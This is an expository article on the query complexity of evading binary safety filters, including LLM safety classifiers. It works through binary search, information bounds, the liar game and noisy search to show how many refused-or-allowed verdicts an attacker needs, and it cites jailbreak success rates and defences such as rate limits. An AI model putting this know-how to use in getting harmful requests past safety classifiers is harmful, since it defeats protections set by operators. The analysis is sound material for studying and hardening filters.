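# How many binary refusal signals an attacker needs to defeat a safety filter

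## What an attacker sees: one yes-or-no verdict per query

A safety filter is a program that labels each input to a system as refused or allowed. Email services use filters to block spam, banks use them to block fraud, and the companies behind large language models (the systems that write the text in chatbots) use them to block requests for dangerous help. Some filters check a single input, while others, such as the deployed system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), check the user's request together with the model's reply.

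Whatever the filter guards, its users usually find out what it decided. An attacker can exploit this by submitting an input, noting the answer, then changing the input and submitting it again. An input submitted to see the filter's answer is a query, and the answer, refused or allowed, is the verdict. One verdict reveals very little, but an attacker can combine many, and for some kinds of filter it is possible to calculate exactly how many an attacker needs to get a harmful input through.

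### The attacker

Early research on the problem assumed that the attacker knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic and described an attacker who has to learn about the filter by testing it. Their attacker starts with one input that the filter refuses and one that it allows, and may then submit any input and see the verdict. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, stated the other conditions. The filter does not change during the attack, and it always gives the same input the same verdict. The attacker knows what family of filters it belongs to, but not which one it is. A spammer might know that the filter adds up a weight for each word and refuses any message whose total is too high, without knowing the weights. The spammer can easily get verdicts by opening an account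 with the same email service and sending test messages to that account.

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) assumes a still stronger attacker, with unlimited computing power and knowledge of both the task and the learning algorithm that produced the filter. This attacker lacks only the training examples and any random choices the algorithm made during training, and only its queries are limited. No real attacker is this strong, so a defender can treat the number of queries this one needs as a minimum for any real attacker. It needs queries because it doesn't know which of the filters the algorithm could have produced is in use. If it also had the training examples, and the algorithm used no randomness, it could rebuild the filter and plan the whole attack without submitting a query.

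Deployed filters can return little more than a yes-or-no verdict. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a documentation page for developers who use the company's Claude models, described a response that stopped with the marker "refusal" and no further message. According to the November 2026 version of the page, a refused request sent again to the same model is usually refused again.

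### Evasion and identification

An attacker can use the verdicts for evasion or identification. Evasion means finding one input that the filter allows and that serves the attacker's purpose. Identification means learning the filter's whole decision rule, which usually takes more queries.

Suppose a filter refuses any message with more advertising words than a hidden limit, and the advertiser knows that the limit is somewhere from 1 to 16. An advertiser who needs at least four such words sends a message with four. If the filter allows it, the advertiser has evaded the filter with one query, knowing only that the limit is somewhere from 4 to 16. If the filter refuses it, the limit is 3 or lower, and no message that suits this advertiser will get through. Finding the exact limit takes four queries.

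The difference grows quickly when the rule has more parts. Suppose a filter has a list of 1,000 phrases and is equally likely to block or allow each one, independently of the others. An attacker needs at least 1,000 verdicts to learn the whole list, but only two on average to find one phrase that the filter allows.

Lowd and Meek made evasion the attacker's goal from the start. Nelson and colleagues then showed that, for a large class of filters, an attacker can succeed without learning most of the rule, because one input that gets past every filter still consistent with the verdicts is enough. Both groups measure how far each input is from what the attacker wanted to send. How many fewer queries evasion takes than learning the whole rule depends on how small the attacker needs that distance to be. An advertiser who insists on the largest number of words the filter will allow has to find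 the limit exactly, so evading the filter becomes the same task as learning its rule.

### Twenty queries for a million thresholds

This attacker is the easiest to analyze. Suppose the hidden limit is a whole number from 1 to 1,048,576 (2^20), and the filter allows any input whose strength is at or below that limit. "Strength" can be anything the attacker wants to maximize.

Trying 1, then 2, then 3 and so on could take a million queries, while binary search takes 20. The first query has strength 524,289. If the filter allows it, the limit is 524,289 or higher; if the filter refuses it, the limit is 524,288 or lower. Either result leaves exactly half of the candidates. Each later query halves the remaining candidates, and after the twentieth only one is left. Nelson and colleagues show that binary search needs log₂(G/η) queries, rounded up, to shrink a gap of size G to a tolerance of η, and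 that no other method has a better worst case. An attacker who only needs to be within a given percentage of the limit needs fewer queries. For a limit between 1 and a million and a tolerance of 10%, their formula gives 8 queries if each query is set at the geometric mean of the current bounds.

Even a cleverer attacker could not reliably find the exact limit in 15 queries, because there are too few possible transcripts, a transcript being the full sequence of verdicts the attacker has received. One verdict makes two transcripts possible, two verdicts make four, and N verdicts make at most 2^N. This holds even for an adaptive attacker, who chooses each query after seeing the earlier verdicts. The attacker's plan fixes the first query, the first verdict then fixes the second query, and so on, so the transcript determines everything the attacker has sent and learned. A plan with N queries can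 therefore end in at most 2^N different conclusions. With 19 verdicts, there are at most 524,288 transcripts for 1,048,576 equally likely limits, so the attacker will name the right one at most half the time. With 10 verdicts, the chance is at most 1 in 1,024. Głuch and Urbanke apply the same idea to trained classifiers. If different filters call for different attacks, the attacker needs enough verdicts to tell which attack to use.

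N queries can produce at most 2^N different transcripts, but some attackers get far fewer. Suppose an attacker must write down all the queries in advance. On a scale with a single limit, the verdicts are always "allowed" up to some strength and "refused" from there on, so N queries can produce only N + 1 transcripts. Finding the limit among 1,048,576 possible positions this way takes 1,048,575 queries. Choosing each query based on the earlier verdicts reduces that to 20.

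### How much one verdict carries

Binary search gets the most information from every verdict because each query splits the candidates evenly. Most real queries split them unevenly, and calculating how much a verdict then reveals requires a measure of information. Shannon (1948) introduced this measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, and Stone (2018) explains it from the beginning in *Information Theory*.

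Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. A traveller who passes three forks in the road and needs the right one of eight destinations needs three bits. An attacker facing 2^20 equally likely limits needs 20. A yes-or-no answer can carry anything from zero to one bit, and Stone calls it a category error to confuse the answer with the bit, like mistaking a pint bottle for a pint of milk.

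How much it carries depends on how predictable it was. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rare outcomes carry more. Entropy is the average of this quantity over all the outcomes. For an answer with two possible values, of probability p and 1 − p, the entropy is

H = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a biased coin has less. In Stone's example of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, heads gives 0.15 bits of information and tails gives 3.32, but tails is so rare that the average is only 0.469 bits.

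The attacker wants information about the filter. This is measured by mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another. Here it equals the entropy of the verdict minus the entropy the verdict would still have for someone who already knew the filter. If the filter is fixed and always answers correctly, that person could predict every verdict, so the second term is zero and the mutual information equals the verdict's entropy. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of inputs can achieve. It is one bit for a yes-or-no verdict that is always correct, and lower for one that is sometimes wrong.

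So a verdict carries a full bit only when the attacker considers both answers equally likely. In the example with a million possible limits, suppose the first query is so strong that 99% of them would lead to a refusal. A refusal then still leaves 1,038,090 of the 1,048,576 candidates. An allowed verdict leaves 10,486 and provides 6.6 bits, but it has only a 1% chance of occurring, so the average is 0.081 bits per query. If the filter refuses 99% of the attacker's queries throughout, collecting 20 bits at that average takes at least 248 queries, compared with 20 when both verdicts are equally likely.

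| Share of verdicts that are the same | Bits per verdict, at most | Queries for 20 bits, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 43 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 248 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 1,754 |

One can check the third row by counting. In 250 queries at a 1% pass rate, the filter will typically allow two or three. There are about 2.6 million ways to place two or three allowed verdicts among 250, which is roughly enough to tell a million limits apart. The bound holds for the average refusal rate, and an attacker cannot beat it by mixing queries with different chances of refusal. An attacker who spends 2% of the queries on ones with a 50% chance of passing and the rest on ones certain to be refused also sees 99% refusals, but gets only 0.02 bits per query.

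Figures from deployed filters suggest that one verdict is usually much more common than the other. In automated tests reported in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 86% of jailbreak attempts (inputs meant to get a model past its safeguards) succeeded against an unguarded Claude model, and 4.4% succeeded once the classifiers were in place. If these rates are taken as the odds, each verdict carries at most 0.58 bits without the classifiers and 0.26 bits with them, so adding the classifiers also reduced how much each verdict could reveal. These rates are averages over many attempts, and an attacker who adapts may face different odds on the next one. In ordinary use, acceptances far outnumber refusals. The filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuses 0.05% of production traffic, which comes to about 0.006 bits per verdict.

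An attacker learns the most from queries that the filter refuses half the time, but hardly any ordinary user is refused that often, so sending them makes the attacker stand out. To count the queries of its red-teamers, people who attack a system in order to test it, *Constitutional Classifiers++* counted users with a refusal rate above 5%.

The 248-query figure applies only when the attacker needs 20 bits, either to identify the rule or because only one input in a million would work. If 1% of harmful inputs get through and any of those would do, an attacker who picks harmful inputs at random needs 100 queries on average to find one, and learns almost nothing about the filter.

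### Which assumptions can fail

Binary search depends on order. One verdict can rule out half a million candidates because a refusal at one strength implies a refusal at every higher strength. If the filter instead allows exactly one of 2^20 unrelated inputs, the attacker's uncertainty is still 20 bits, but each refusal removes only one candidate, and the search takes about half a million queries on average. Lowd and Meek describe a similar case in which the filter allows only two inputs. The attacker happens to know one but would much prefer the other, and can find it only by guessing or by exhaustive search.

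The filter may also change during the attack. In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, Anthropic tells customers that the model's filters "are still being refined", and any update can make earlier verdicts out of date. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues consider a filter that retrains on the queries it receives. If the defender labels everything the attacker sends as malicious, the filter may well block the attack, but it will also start to refuse innocent inputs that resemble the attacker's harmless probes, and an attacker might be satisfied with that damage alone.

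Lowd and Meek also assume that the attacker can choose inputs freely, which they themselves called an idealization. A spam filter classifies a message by its features, such as which words appear in it. The attacker may calculate that the ideal next query has a certain combination of features and find that no real email has it. Nelson and colleagues list this among their open problems, and how much it slows an attacker surely depends on the kind of input.

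Defenders can limit what an attacker learns in three ways. A rate limit caps the number of queries per account or per period, and so caps N in 2^N until the attacker opens more accounts. Verdict coarsening reduces what the user learns from each query, for example by replacing a score with a label, or a label with nothing. Anthropic has done the opposite, and by November 2026 its refusals came with a policy category and a short explanation. If there were three such categories and they and "allowed" were all equally likely, each reply would carry two bits instead of one. Response noise, whether deliberate or accidental, makes some verdicts wrong, so the attacker can't rely on any single verdict, as in a game of twenty questions where the answerer may lie.

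## Ulam's game: searching when some answers are lies

Someone thinks of a number between one and a million, and another player tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. If every answer is true, 20 questions are enough. In his memoir *Adventures of a Mathematician* (1976), Stanisław Ulam asked how many it would take if the person answering could lie once or twice. Alfréd Rényi had introduced the same game in 1961, in a paper based on Bar Kokhba, a Hungarian version of twenty questions, but few people noticed it, and Ulam had the idea independently. Elwyn Berlekamp's 1964 thesis studied the same problem in another form. As Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang (2022) explain in *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback*, the thesis was about sending a message over an unreliable line when the sender can see what arrives. Each bit sent is an answer, and each bit that arrives flipped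 is a lie.

In the Rényi–Ulam game, the answerer thinks of one of n objects and the questioner asks q yes-or-no questions of the form "is the object in this set?". The questioner hears each answer before choosing the next question. Up to k of the answers may be false, and both players know k. The questioner wins by identifying the object with certainty. Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, let the answerer play without choosing an object at the start, provided that at least one object always fits all but at most k of the answers. A winning strategy therefore has to work even if the answerer settles on an object during the game. An attacker searching for a filter's hidden limit is like the questioner, and the filter's false verdicts correspond to the lies.

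### How many questions the lies cost

The simplest protection against lies is to repeat questions. A questioner who faces at most one lie can ask about each of the number's 20 binary digits twice, and a third time if the two answers disagree. That takes at most 41 questions. *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) shows that no method does better if every question has to be about a single digit.

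Questions about other sets can do much better, and Berlekamp found a limit on how much. The argument counts transcripts, as in the game without lies. Once the questioner has a plan, an object and a choice of which answers are false together determine the whole transcript. Two different objects must never lead to the same transcript, because the questioner could not tell them apart. One object with two different sets of lies can't do so either, since at the first point where the sets differ, the same question gets opposite answers. Every combination of an object and a set of lies therefore needs a transcript of its own, and only 2^q transcripts exist. If C(q,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the q answers, the questioner can win only if

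2^q ≥ n × [C(q,0) + C(q,1) + … + C(q,k)].

With one lie, the bracket is 1 + q. For a million objects, 24 questions are too few, because there are 25 million combinations and only 16.8 million transcripts. With 25 questions there are 26 million combinations and 33.6 million transcripts, so 25 is the smallest number the bound permits. With two lies, 28 questions are too few (407 million combinations for 268 million transcripts), and the bound gives 29. With three lies it gives 33.

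### Keeping the candidates balanced

The bound shows that finding one of a million objects with one lie takes at least 25 questions. Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 are enough, and Osthus and Watkinson later found a short strategy that achieves this.

The questioner first asks about each of the 20 binary digits once. One number then fits every answer, and up to 20 others fit all but one, each differing from the first number in a single digit. Five questions remain. If the answerer has already lied, the secret number is one of those 20, and the remaining answers will all be true. If the secret number is the one that fits every answer, the answerer may lie in one of the last five answers or not at all, which makes six possibilities. There are therefore at most 26 possibilities, and five questions can produce 32 different sequences of answers.

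The questioner next asks whether the chosen number is in a set containing the perfectly fitting number and 11 of the others. After a "yes", the numbers outside the set contradict two answers and drop out. The perfect fit now has five possibilities and the 11 others have one each, making 16 in all, with four questions left. After a "no", the 11 drop out and the former perfect fit joins the rest. At most ten candidates remain and the answerer has no lies left, so ordinary binary search can find the number. The questioner keeps dividing the possibilities so that neither answer leaves too many.

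This works for any number of lies. Berlekamp gave each candidate a weight, equal to the number of ways the answerer could still place the remaining lies if that candidate were the right one. For any question, the total weights after a "yes" and after a "no" add up to the total before it. A clever answerer picks whichever answer leaves more weight, so the questioner tries to make the two equal. With two lies, the 20 digit questions leave one number that fits every answer, 20 that contradict one answer and 190 that contradict two. With nine questions left, each number in these groups has a weight of 46, 10 or 1 respectively, for a total of 436. This is below 2^9 = 512, and nine well-balanced questions find the number, so 29 questions are enough.

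For three lies, 33 questions are enough. Gupta and colleagues credit Guzicki (1990) and Deppe (2000) with the optimal strategies for two and three lies. According to Osthus and Watkinson, mathematicians have worked out the exact answer for a million objects with any number of lies. The bound is not always attainable when n is small. With five objects and one lie, it permits five questions, but the questioner needs six. Because five is odd, the first question puts at least three objects on one side. If the answer points to that side, the remaining weight is at least 17, which is too much for four questions.

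Each query to a filter only compares its limit with one strength, so an attacker can't ask whether the limit belongs to an arbitrary set of 12 numbers. Rivest, Meyer and colleagues (1980), in *Coping with errors in binary search procedures*, found that comparisons alone are nearly as good as arbitrary questions. If up to k answers can be lies, the questioner needs at most k more questions than Berlekamp's bound.

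| Possible lies | Berlekamp's bound | Comparisons that are always enough | Asking about single digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 25 | 26 | 41 |
| 2 | 29 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 33 | 36 | 83 |
| 10 | 56 | 66 | 230 |

The first lie adds five or six queries to an attacker's search, and later lies add fewer. In the bound, the fourth to tenth lies add 23 questions, just over three each. Long (1992), in *Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle*, proved that the method of Rivest and colleagues never needs more than a constant multiple of log n + k comparisons, so the number of extra comparisons per lie stays bounded however many lies there are.

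### Lying on a fixed fraction of the answers

An answerer with three lies can't do much against someone who asks thousands of questions. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, instead let the answerer lie on a fixed fraction r of the answers. Below a certain value of r, the questioner can win with a number of questions proportional to log n. Above it, the questioner can't be sure of winning at all, even with unlimited questions. The value depends on the rules:

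- It is 1/3 if the answerer may place the lies anywhere, as long as they make up no more than a fraction r of all the answers.
- It is 1/4 if the answerer also sees every question before answering any.
- It is 1/2 if the false answers may never exceed a fraction r of those given so far.

Gupta and Zhang (2024) give a proof of the 1/3 threshold in *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback*. For example, suppose there are three candidates and 30 questions, and the answerer may lie up to ten times. Any question that separates the candidates puts one on one side and two on the other, and the answerer gives the answer that contradicts only one. After 30 questions the candidates have at most 30 contradictions between them, and if each has ten, all three are still possible.

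The questioner might try to eliminate two of the candidates by giving them 15 contradictions each. To prevent this, once the candidate with the second-fewest contradictions reaches ten, the answerer gives only answers that fit it. If this happens after m questions, two candidates already have at least ten contradictions each, so the third has at most m − 20. The remaining 30 − m questions can bring it to ten at most. Two candidates therefore survive, and the questioner can't tell which is right. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the number of lies allowed grows in proportion.

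When the questioner has to submit all q questions at once, the answerer needs fewer lies to keep the right candidate hidden. Each candidate has its own list of q true answers, and if there are many candidates, at least two of these lists differ in about half the places or fewer. The answerer can give the shared answer where those two lists agree and follow each list in half of the places where they differ. At most about a quarter of the answers are then false, whichever of the two candidates is right. A questioner who can adapt can focus later questions on telling those two apart.

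The 1/2 threshold is higher because the limit on lies applies after every answer, which restricts when the answerer can lie. At r = 40%, the first two answers must be true. If the limit applied only to the total, the first 12 of 30 answers could all be false.

Dhagat and colleagues show that the 1/3 threshold still holds for an attacker who can only make comparisons. The number of comparisons needed rises steeply as the share of false answers approaches that threshold. By the formula of Rivest and colleagues, 36 comparisons are enough to find one of a million limits when up to 10% of the answers are false. At 20% the figure is a little over 100, and at 30% about 1,600. If the attacker sends all the comparisons before seeing any answers, even hundreds of them can distinguish only five possible limits with 10% false answers, because the answerer can concentrate the lies on the comparison that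 the attacker repeated least.

The attacker doesn't have to wait for every verdict, though. In a 2002 survey, Pelc asked how many batches of questions it takes to do about as well as a fully adaptive questioner. Gupta and colleagues showed that for any given fraction of lies below 1/3, a fixed number of batches is enough, regardless of the number of objects. The number of batches must grow as the fraction approaches 1/3. Their result is for arbitrary questions, so it may not apply to an attacker limited to comparisons.

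All these thresholds assume that the answerer chooses lies to hinder the questioner as much as possible. If the errors were random and independent, the questioner could find the object with near certainty at any error rate below 1/2, as Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) show in *Noisy searching*.

### When only one of the answers can be false

A filter's operator has a strong reason not to allow a harmful input that the filter's rule would refuse, because the attacker then succeeds. A false refusal doesn't let a harmful input through, so a filter designed to mislead attackers would use only false refusals. Rivest and colleagues call this the half-lie version of the game, in which every "yes" is true but a "no" may be false.

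For a fixed number of lies, the restriction makes little difference. Dumitriu and Spencer report a result by Cicalese and Mundici that, with one half-lie and many questions, the questioner can handle about twice as many objects as with one ordinary lie, which saves about one question. *Coding with Noiseless Feedback over the Z-channel* (Deppe, Lebedev and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula for k half-lies, which implies a saving of about k questions.

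With a fixed fraction of lies, the difference is much larger. Deppe and colleagues show that an adaptive questioner can find the object with certainty for any fraction of half-lies below 100%. Part of their method translates easily into an attack on a filter with a hidden limit. The attacker always submits an input one step stronger than the strongest one allowed so far. Every "allowed" is true, so the attacker moves up a step permanently, while a false refusal wastes one query. If the filter gives at most t false refusals in q queries, the attacker is certain to reach any limit up to q − t.

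This climb is slow. The full method is much faster because it uses arbitrary questions. By its formula, finding one of a million objects takes roughly 160 questions if half the answers may be false refusals, and roughly 5,300 if 90% may be. If the questioner has to write all the questions in advance, half-lies are as damaging as ordinary lies, and the threshold is again 1/4.

### What strategic errors do to an attacker

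The thresholds are for identifying a filter's limit with certainty, and an attacker often needs less than that. Suppose the limit is 900,000 on the scale of about a million, and the attacker uses ordinary binary search. The filter falsely refuses the first query, at strength 524,289, so the attacker tries only lower strengths, and the filter allows the remaining 19 queries. The attacker wrongly concludes that the limit is 524,288. But the filter let a harmful input through on the second query, at strength 262,145, one query later than it would have without the false refusal.

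An attacker who needs a stronger input would have to notice the mistake. The attacker could do so from the 19 allowed verdicts in a row, which would otherwise be a strange coincidence. Resubmitting the first input would then show whether its verdict was wrong, provided the filter decided afresh each time. With a filter that repeats its earlier verdict, the attacker would have to try a slightly different strength and hope for a truthful answer.

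When an adversarial answerer lies too often for the questioner to identify the object with certainty, the questioner may still be able to narrow it down to a short list. Gupta and Zhang show that the list can be cut to two candidates for any fraction of lies below 3/7, or about 43%. The questioner ranks the candidates by how many answers contradict them and repeatedly asks whether the object has an odd-numbered place in the ranking, updating the ranking after each answer. At 40% lies, a questioner who picks one of the last two candidates at random will be right half the time, however the answerer lied. If the candidates are limits on a single scale, an attacker doesn't have to guess, because an input at the lower of the two limits satisfies the filter's rule in either case. The filter may falsely refuse that input too, but only until it has used up its allowed lies.

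The 3/7 figure is a best case for the attacker because it assumes the attacker can ask any question. For longer lists, the exact thresholds are unknown. Gupta and Zhang prove that narrowing the search to three candidates is impossible when the fraction of lies can reach 7/15 (46.7%) or more, and that the ranking method fails at about 46.3%. *The Local Lemma is asymptotically tight for SAT* (2010) reports a result under a much weaker promise than a cap on total lies. If the answerer never lies more than a certain number of times in a row, the questioner can't always find the object but can still rule out most of the candidates.

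Lies delay an attacker far more when the inputs have no order. If only one of a million unrelated inputs gets through, a filter allowed one false refusal can use it on that input, and the attacker has to go through the whole list again to be sure of finding it. Fraknói, Márton and colleagues (2021) prove a general version in *On the Rényi–Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries*: if each question can cover at most m of the n objects, every extra lie adds at least n/m questions, rounded down. Here each query covers one input, so each extra lie adds at least a million queries, compared with about five when the inputs can be ordered on a scale.

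The game also assumes a cap on the false answers that one questioner receives, and a filter's operator may have no such cap. Companies have to limit false refusals because customers complain, but that limit applies to the total across all customers. If an attacker sends 1,000 of the 10 million queries a filter handles, refusing all of them adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. The attacker then learns nothing, since every input gets the same verdict. But an operator who doesn't know which account belongs to the attacker has to impose the same rate of false refusals on everybody. Even at a rate of 10%, which would drive many customers away, an attacker searching a million possible limits for the filter's actual one would need at most 36 queries instead of 20.

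## Searching for a threshold when verdicts are randomly wrong

In Ulam's game, the answerer decides when to lie. A filter can instead make mistakes at random, perhaps because it runs a language model whose output varies, or because its operator adds errors on purpose. Random errors usually hinder the attacker less than well-timed lies. But any number of them can occur, so the attacker can become very confident of the threshold without ever being certain.

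The standard version of the problem has n possible limits on a single scale. The filter should allow every input up to its hidden limit and refuse every stronger one, but each verdict is independently wrong with probability p. Sending the same input again therefore gives a new, independent verdict. At p = 0 this is ordinary binary search, and at p = 1/2 the verdicts give no information about the limit.

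If the filter acts on its wrong verdicts, an attacker who wants to get one harmful input through doesn't need to search. At p = 0.1 the filter lets even the strongest input through one time in ten, so the attacker succeeds after ten attempts on average. The limit matters to an attacker who needs an input that gets through most of the time, such as a spammer with a million messages to send.

### Why channel capacity sets a floor

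Even someone who knew the limit could not predict the filter's errors, which leaves each verdict with an entropy of H(p). A query therefore provides at most 1 − H(p) bits about the limit, which is the channel capacity of a verdict that is equally likely to be wrong in either direction. To collect the log₂ n bits that identify the limit, the attacker needs about

log₂ n / (1 − H(p))

queries. For a million limits, that is about 38 queries at p = 0.1, 168 at 0.3, 686 at 0.4 and 2,760 at 0.45. Near one half, the capacity shrinks with the square of the distance from one half, which is why going from 0.4 to 0.45 makes the search four times as long.

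An attacker can't get below this floor by adapting queries to earlier answers. Gretta and Price (2023) prove this in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* by turning any search method into a way of sending a message. The sender knows the threshold, the receiver runs the search, and each answer travels over an unreliable line. Shannon showed in 1956 that letting the sender see what arrives doesn't increase such a line's capacity, so that capacity limits how fast any search can be.

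The minimum average number of queries is slightly lower for an attacker who accepts some chance δ of failure. The attacker can give up before the first query with probability just under δ and search properly otherwise, which multiplies the average number of queries by about 1 − δ. Gretta and Price use this trick in one of their algorithms. They also show that essentially no other saving is possible, because any method that succeeds with probability 1 − δ must use nearly the full number of queries with probability almost 1 − δ.

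At low error rates, random errors are no easier to handle than a capped number of lies. At a 10% error rate, random errors require at least 38 queries, slightly more than the 36 comparisons that are enough against capped lies. The cap allows at most three false answers in 36, while random errors exceed three about half the time. At 30%, the answerer's freedom to choose which answers are false matters far more than the cap, and the minimum for random errors is only about a tenth of the figure for capped lies.

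### Query the median, reweight, repeat

An attacker can get close to the floor by keeping a probability for every possible limit. At the start they are all equal. The attacker then repeats three steps:

1. Send the input whose strength splits the total probability most evenly, which puts it at or next to the median.
2. If the filter allows it, multiply the probability of every limit at or above that strength by 1 − p, and the probability of every lower limit by p. If the filter refuses it, do the reverse.
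3. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one, and stop if one limit has reached 1 − δ.

Suppose there are eight possible limits, the true limit is 6, and p = 0.1. In the run below, the filter's first verdict is wrong and the rest are right. Limit 8 has the same probability as limit 7 throughout.

| Query | Strength | Verdict | Limit 4 | Limit 5 | Limit 6 | Limit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
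| 1 | 5 | refused (wrong) | 22.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 3 | allowed | 37.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 4 | allowed | 63.3% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 5 | allowed | 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 6 | allowed | 3.4% | 3.4% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 6 | 7 | refused | 7.6% | 7.6% | 68.5% | 7.6% |
| 7 | 6 | allowed | 1.0% | 1.0% | 80.1% | 8.9% |
| 8 | 7 | refused | 1.2% | 1.2% | 95.1% | 1.2% |

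Ordinary binary search would have stopped after the third query and reported a limit of 4. Here the attacker continues, because limit 4 has a probability of only 63%. Strength 5 again splits the probability most evenly, so the attacker rechecks the wrong verdict there without needing a special rule. The second verdict at strength 5 cancels the first, and the search moves up to the true limit.

Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2025), in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, explain why this uses nearly all of the capacity. They skip the rescaling and multiply each weight by 2(1 − p) or 2p. At p = 0.1, a correct verdict multiplies the true limit's weight by 1.8, a gain of 0.85 bits, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.2, a loss of 2.32 bits. With nine correct verdicts for every wrong one, the average gain is 0.531 bits per query, which equals the capacity. The combined weight of the other limits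 starts at about n and does not grow on average, so the true limit stands out once its weight has risen from 1 to about n/δ, a gain of log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) bits.

A perfectly even split rarely exists, so they choose at random between the two strengths nearest the median, with odds that make the split even on average. If every limit is equally likely at the start, they prove that the average number of queries is at most

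(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + 3) / (1 − H(p)).

For a million limits, 99% confidence and p = 0.1, this comes to 56 queries. An operator might deliberately pick a limit that is awkward for the algorithm, but the attacker can counter this by shifting the scale by a random amount, though this takes some extra queries.

The attacker doesn't have to know p exactly. Gretta and Price's analysis implies that an attacker who overestimates p still gains at least as much information per query as the assumed error rate would allow. If the attacker assumes a 40% error rate and the filter makes no errors, each query adds 0.26 bits. The search then takes about 76 queries, plus extra ones for confidence, compared with 20 for an attacker who knew the verdicts were reliable.

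### What repeating every query costs

A more obvious approach is to run ordinary binary search, but send each input several times and take the majority verdict. With a million possible limits, the search makes 20 decisions, and a single wrong one makes the result wrong. To be 99% sure that the whole search is correct, the attacker needs each majority to be wrong at most once in 2,000. At p = 0.1, that takes 11 repetitions per input, or 220 queries in total.

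The attacker can save more than half of these queries by repeating each one only until one answer is far enough ahead of the other. Gu and Xu (2023) analyze this rule in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*. In the example, a lead of four is enough and takes five queries on average to reach, so the whole search needs about 100. That is still nearly twice the Bayesian method's average, which is at most 56.

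In general, binary search makes about log₂ n decisions, so each may fail with probability at most δ / log₂ n. The chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of repetitions. The attacker therefore needs a number of repetitions proportional to log(log n / δ), which equals log log n + log(1/δ), and the whole search takes a number of queries proportional to

log n × (log log n + log(1/δ)).

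The log log n term comes from having to protect every decision separately against wrong verdicts. It is small in practice, since log₂ log₂ n is 4.3 for a million limits and 5.3 for a trillion. The other term often adds more queries, because repetition uses extra queries to reach confidence at every step, while the Bayesian method does so only once, at the end. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, conjectures that no method based on repeating queries can avoid the extra logarithmic factor.

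### The price of confidence

Gu and Xu worked out how many queries the best possible method needs on average to find the limit with probability 1 − δ. Up to a factor that approaches 1 as n grows, the answer is

(1 − δ) log₂ n / (1 − H(p)) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)).

The second term is the number of queries needed to become confident in the answer. An attacker who believes the limit is 6 has to rule out both 5 and 7. Only queries at strength 6 distinguish 5 from 6, and only queries at strength 7 distinguish 6 from 7. Each such verdict changes the odds between the two limits being compared by a factor of (1 − p)/p, which is 9 at p = 0.1. The change is in the right direction with probability 1 − p and in the wrong direction with probability p, so the average progress is (1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p) bits per query. The odds of 6 over 5 and of 6 over 7 must each reach about 1/δ, which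 is why the term includes a factor of 2.

Gretta and Price quote the same result without the factor of 2 because they write the error rate p as 1/2 − ε, so 1 − 2p equals 2ε and the twos cancel. Dereniowski and colleagues keep the 1 − 2p but omit the factor of 2, which makes the term half as large as it should be, enough to rule out only one neighbour.

To reach this number, an attacker first finds a likely limit with moderate confidence, then tests it against its neighbours and starts again if the limit fails. Failures are rare enough that restarts add little to the total. The table gives the figures for a million possible limits and 99% confidence.

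| Wrong verdicts | Bits per verdict | Queries without the confidence term | Queries by Gu and Xu's formula | Bayesian method, average at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.531 | 38 | 42 | 56 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 168 | 193 | 249 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 686 | 793 | 1,018 |
| 45% | 0.0072 | 2,760 | 3,190 | 4,093 |

The figures from Gu and Xu's formula leave out smaller terms that may still matter at a million limits. The figures in the last column hold for any number of limits.

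An attacker who can send a few thousand queries can reach the limit even when 45% of verdicts are wrong and the filter is barely better than chance. An error rate that high would also make the filter useless to everyone else.

### From a 1974 paper to a correct proof

Burnashev and Zigangirov solved the problem in 1974, in a paper written in Russian. Their bound contains the term log₂((1 − p)/p), which Dereniowski and colleagues replace with 3. Dereniowski and colleagues call the older term unnatural because it grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero, even though the problem then becomes ordinary binary search. However, the newer bound is lower only when fewer than one verdict in nine is wrong. At 45% wrong verdicts, the 1974 bound gives about 3,720 queries for the case in the table, while the newer bound gives 4,093.

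Computer scientists overlooked the 1974 paper for decades. As Dereniowski and colleagues point out, it had more than 100 citations, but Pelc's well-known survey doesn't mention it, and until recently nobody had published the proof in English. In 1994 Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal independently showed that a constant multiple of log n queries is enough, though their constant was larger than necessary. In 2008 Ben-Or and Hassidim rediscovered essentially the same algorithm as the 1974 paper and claimed a bound with the right constant.

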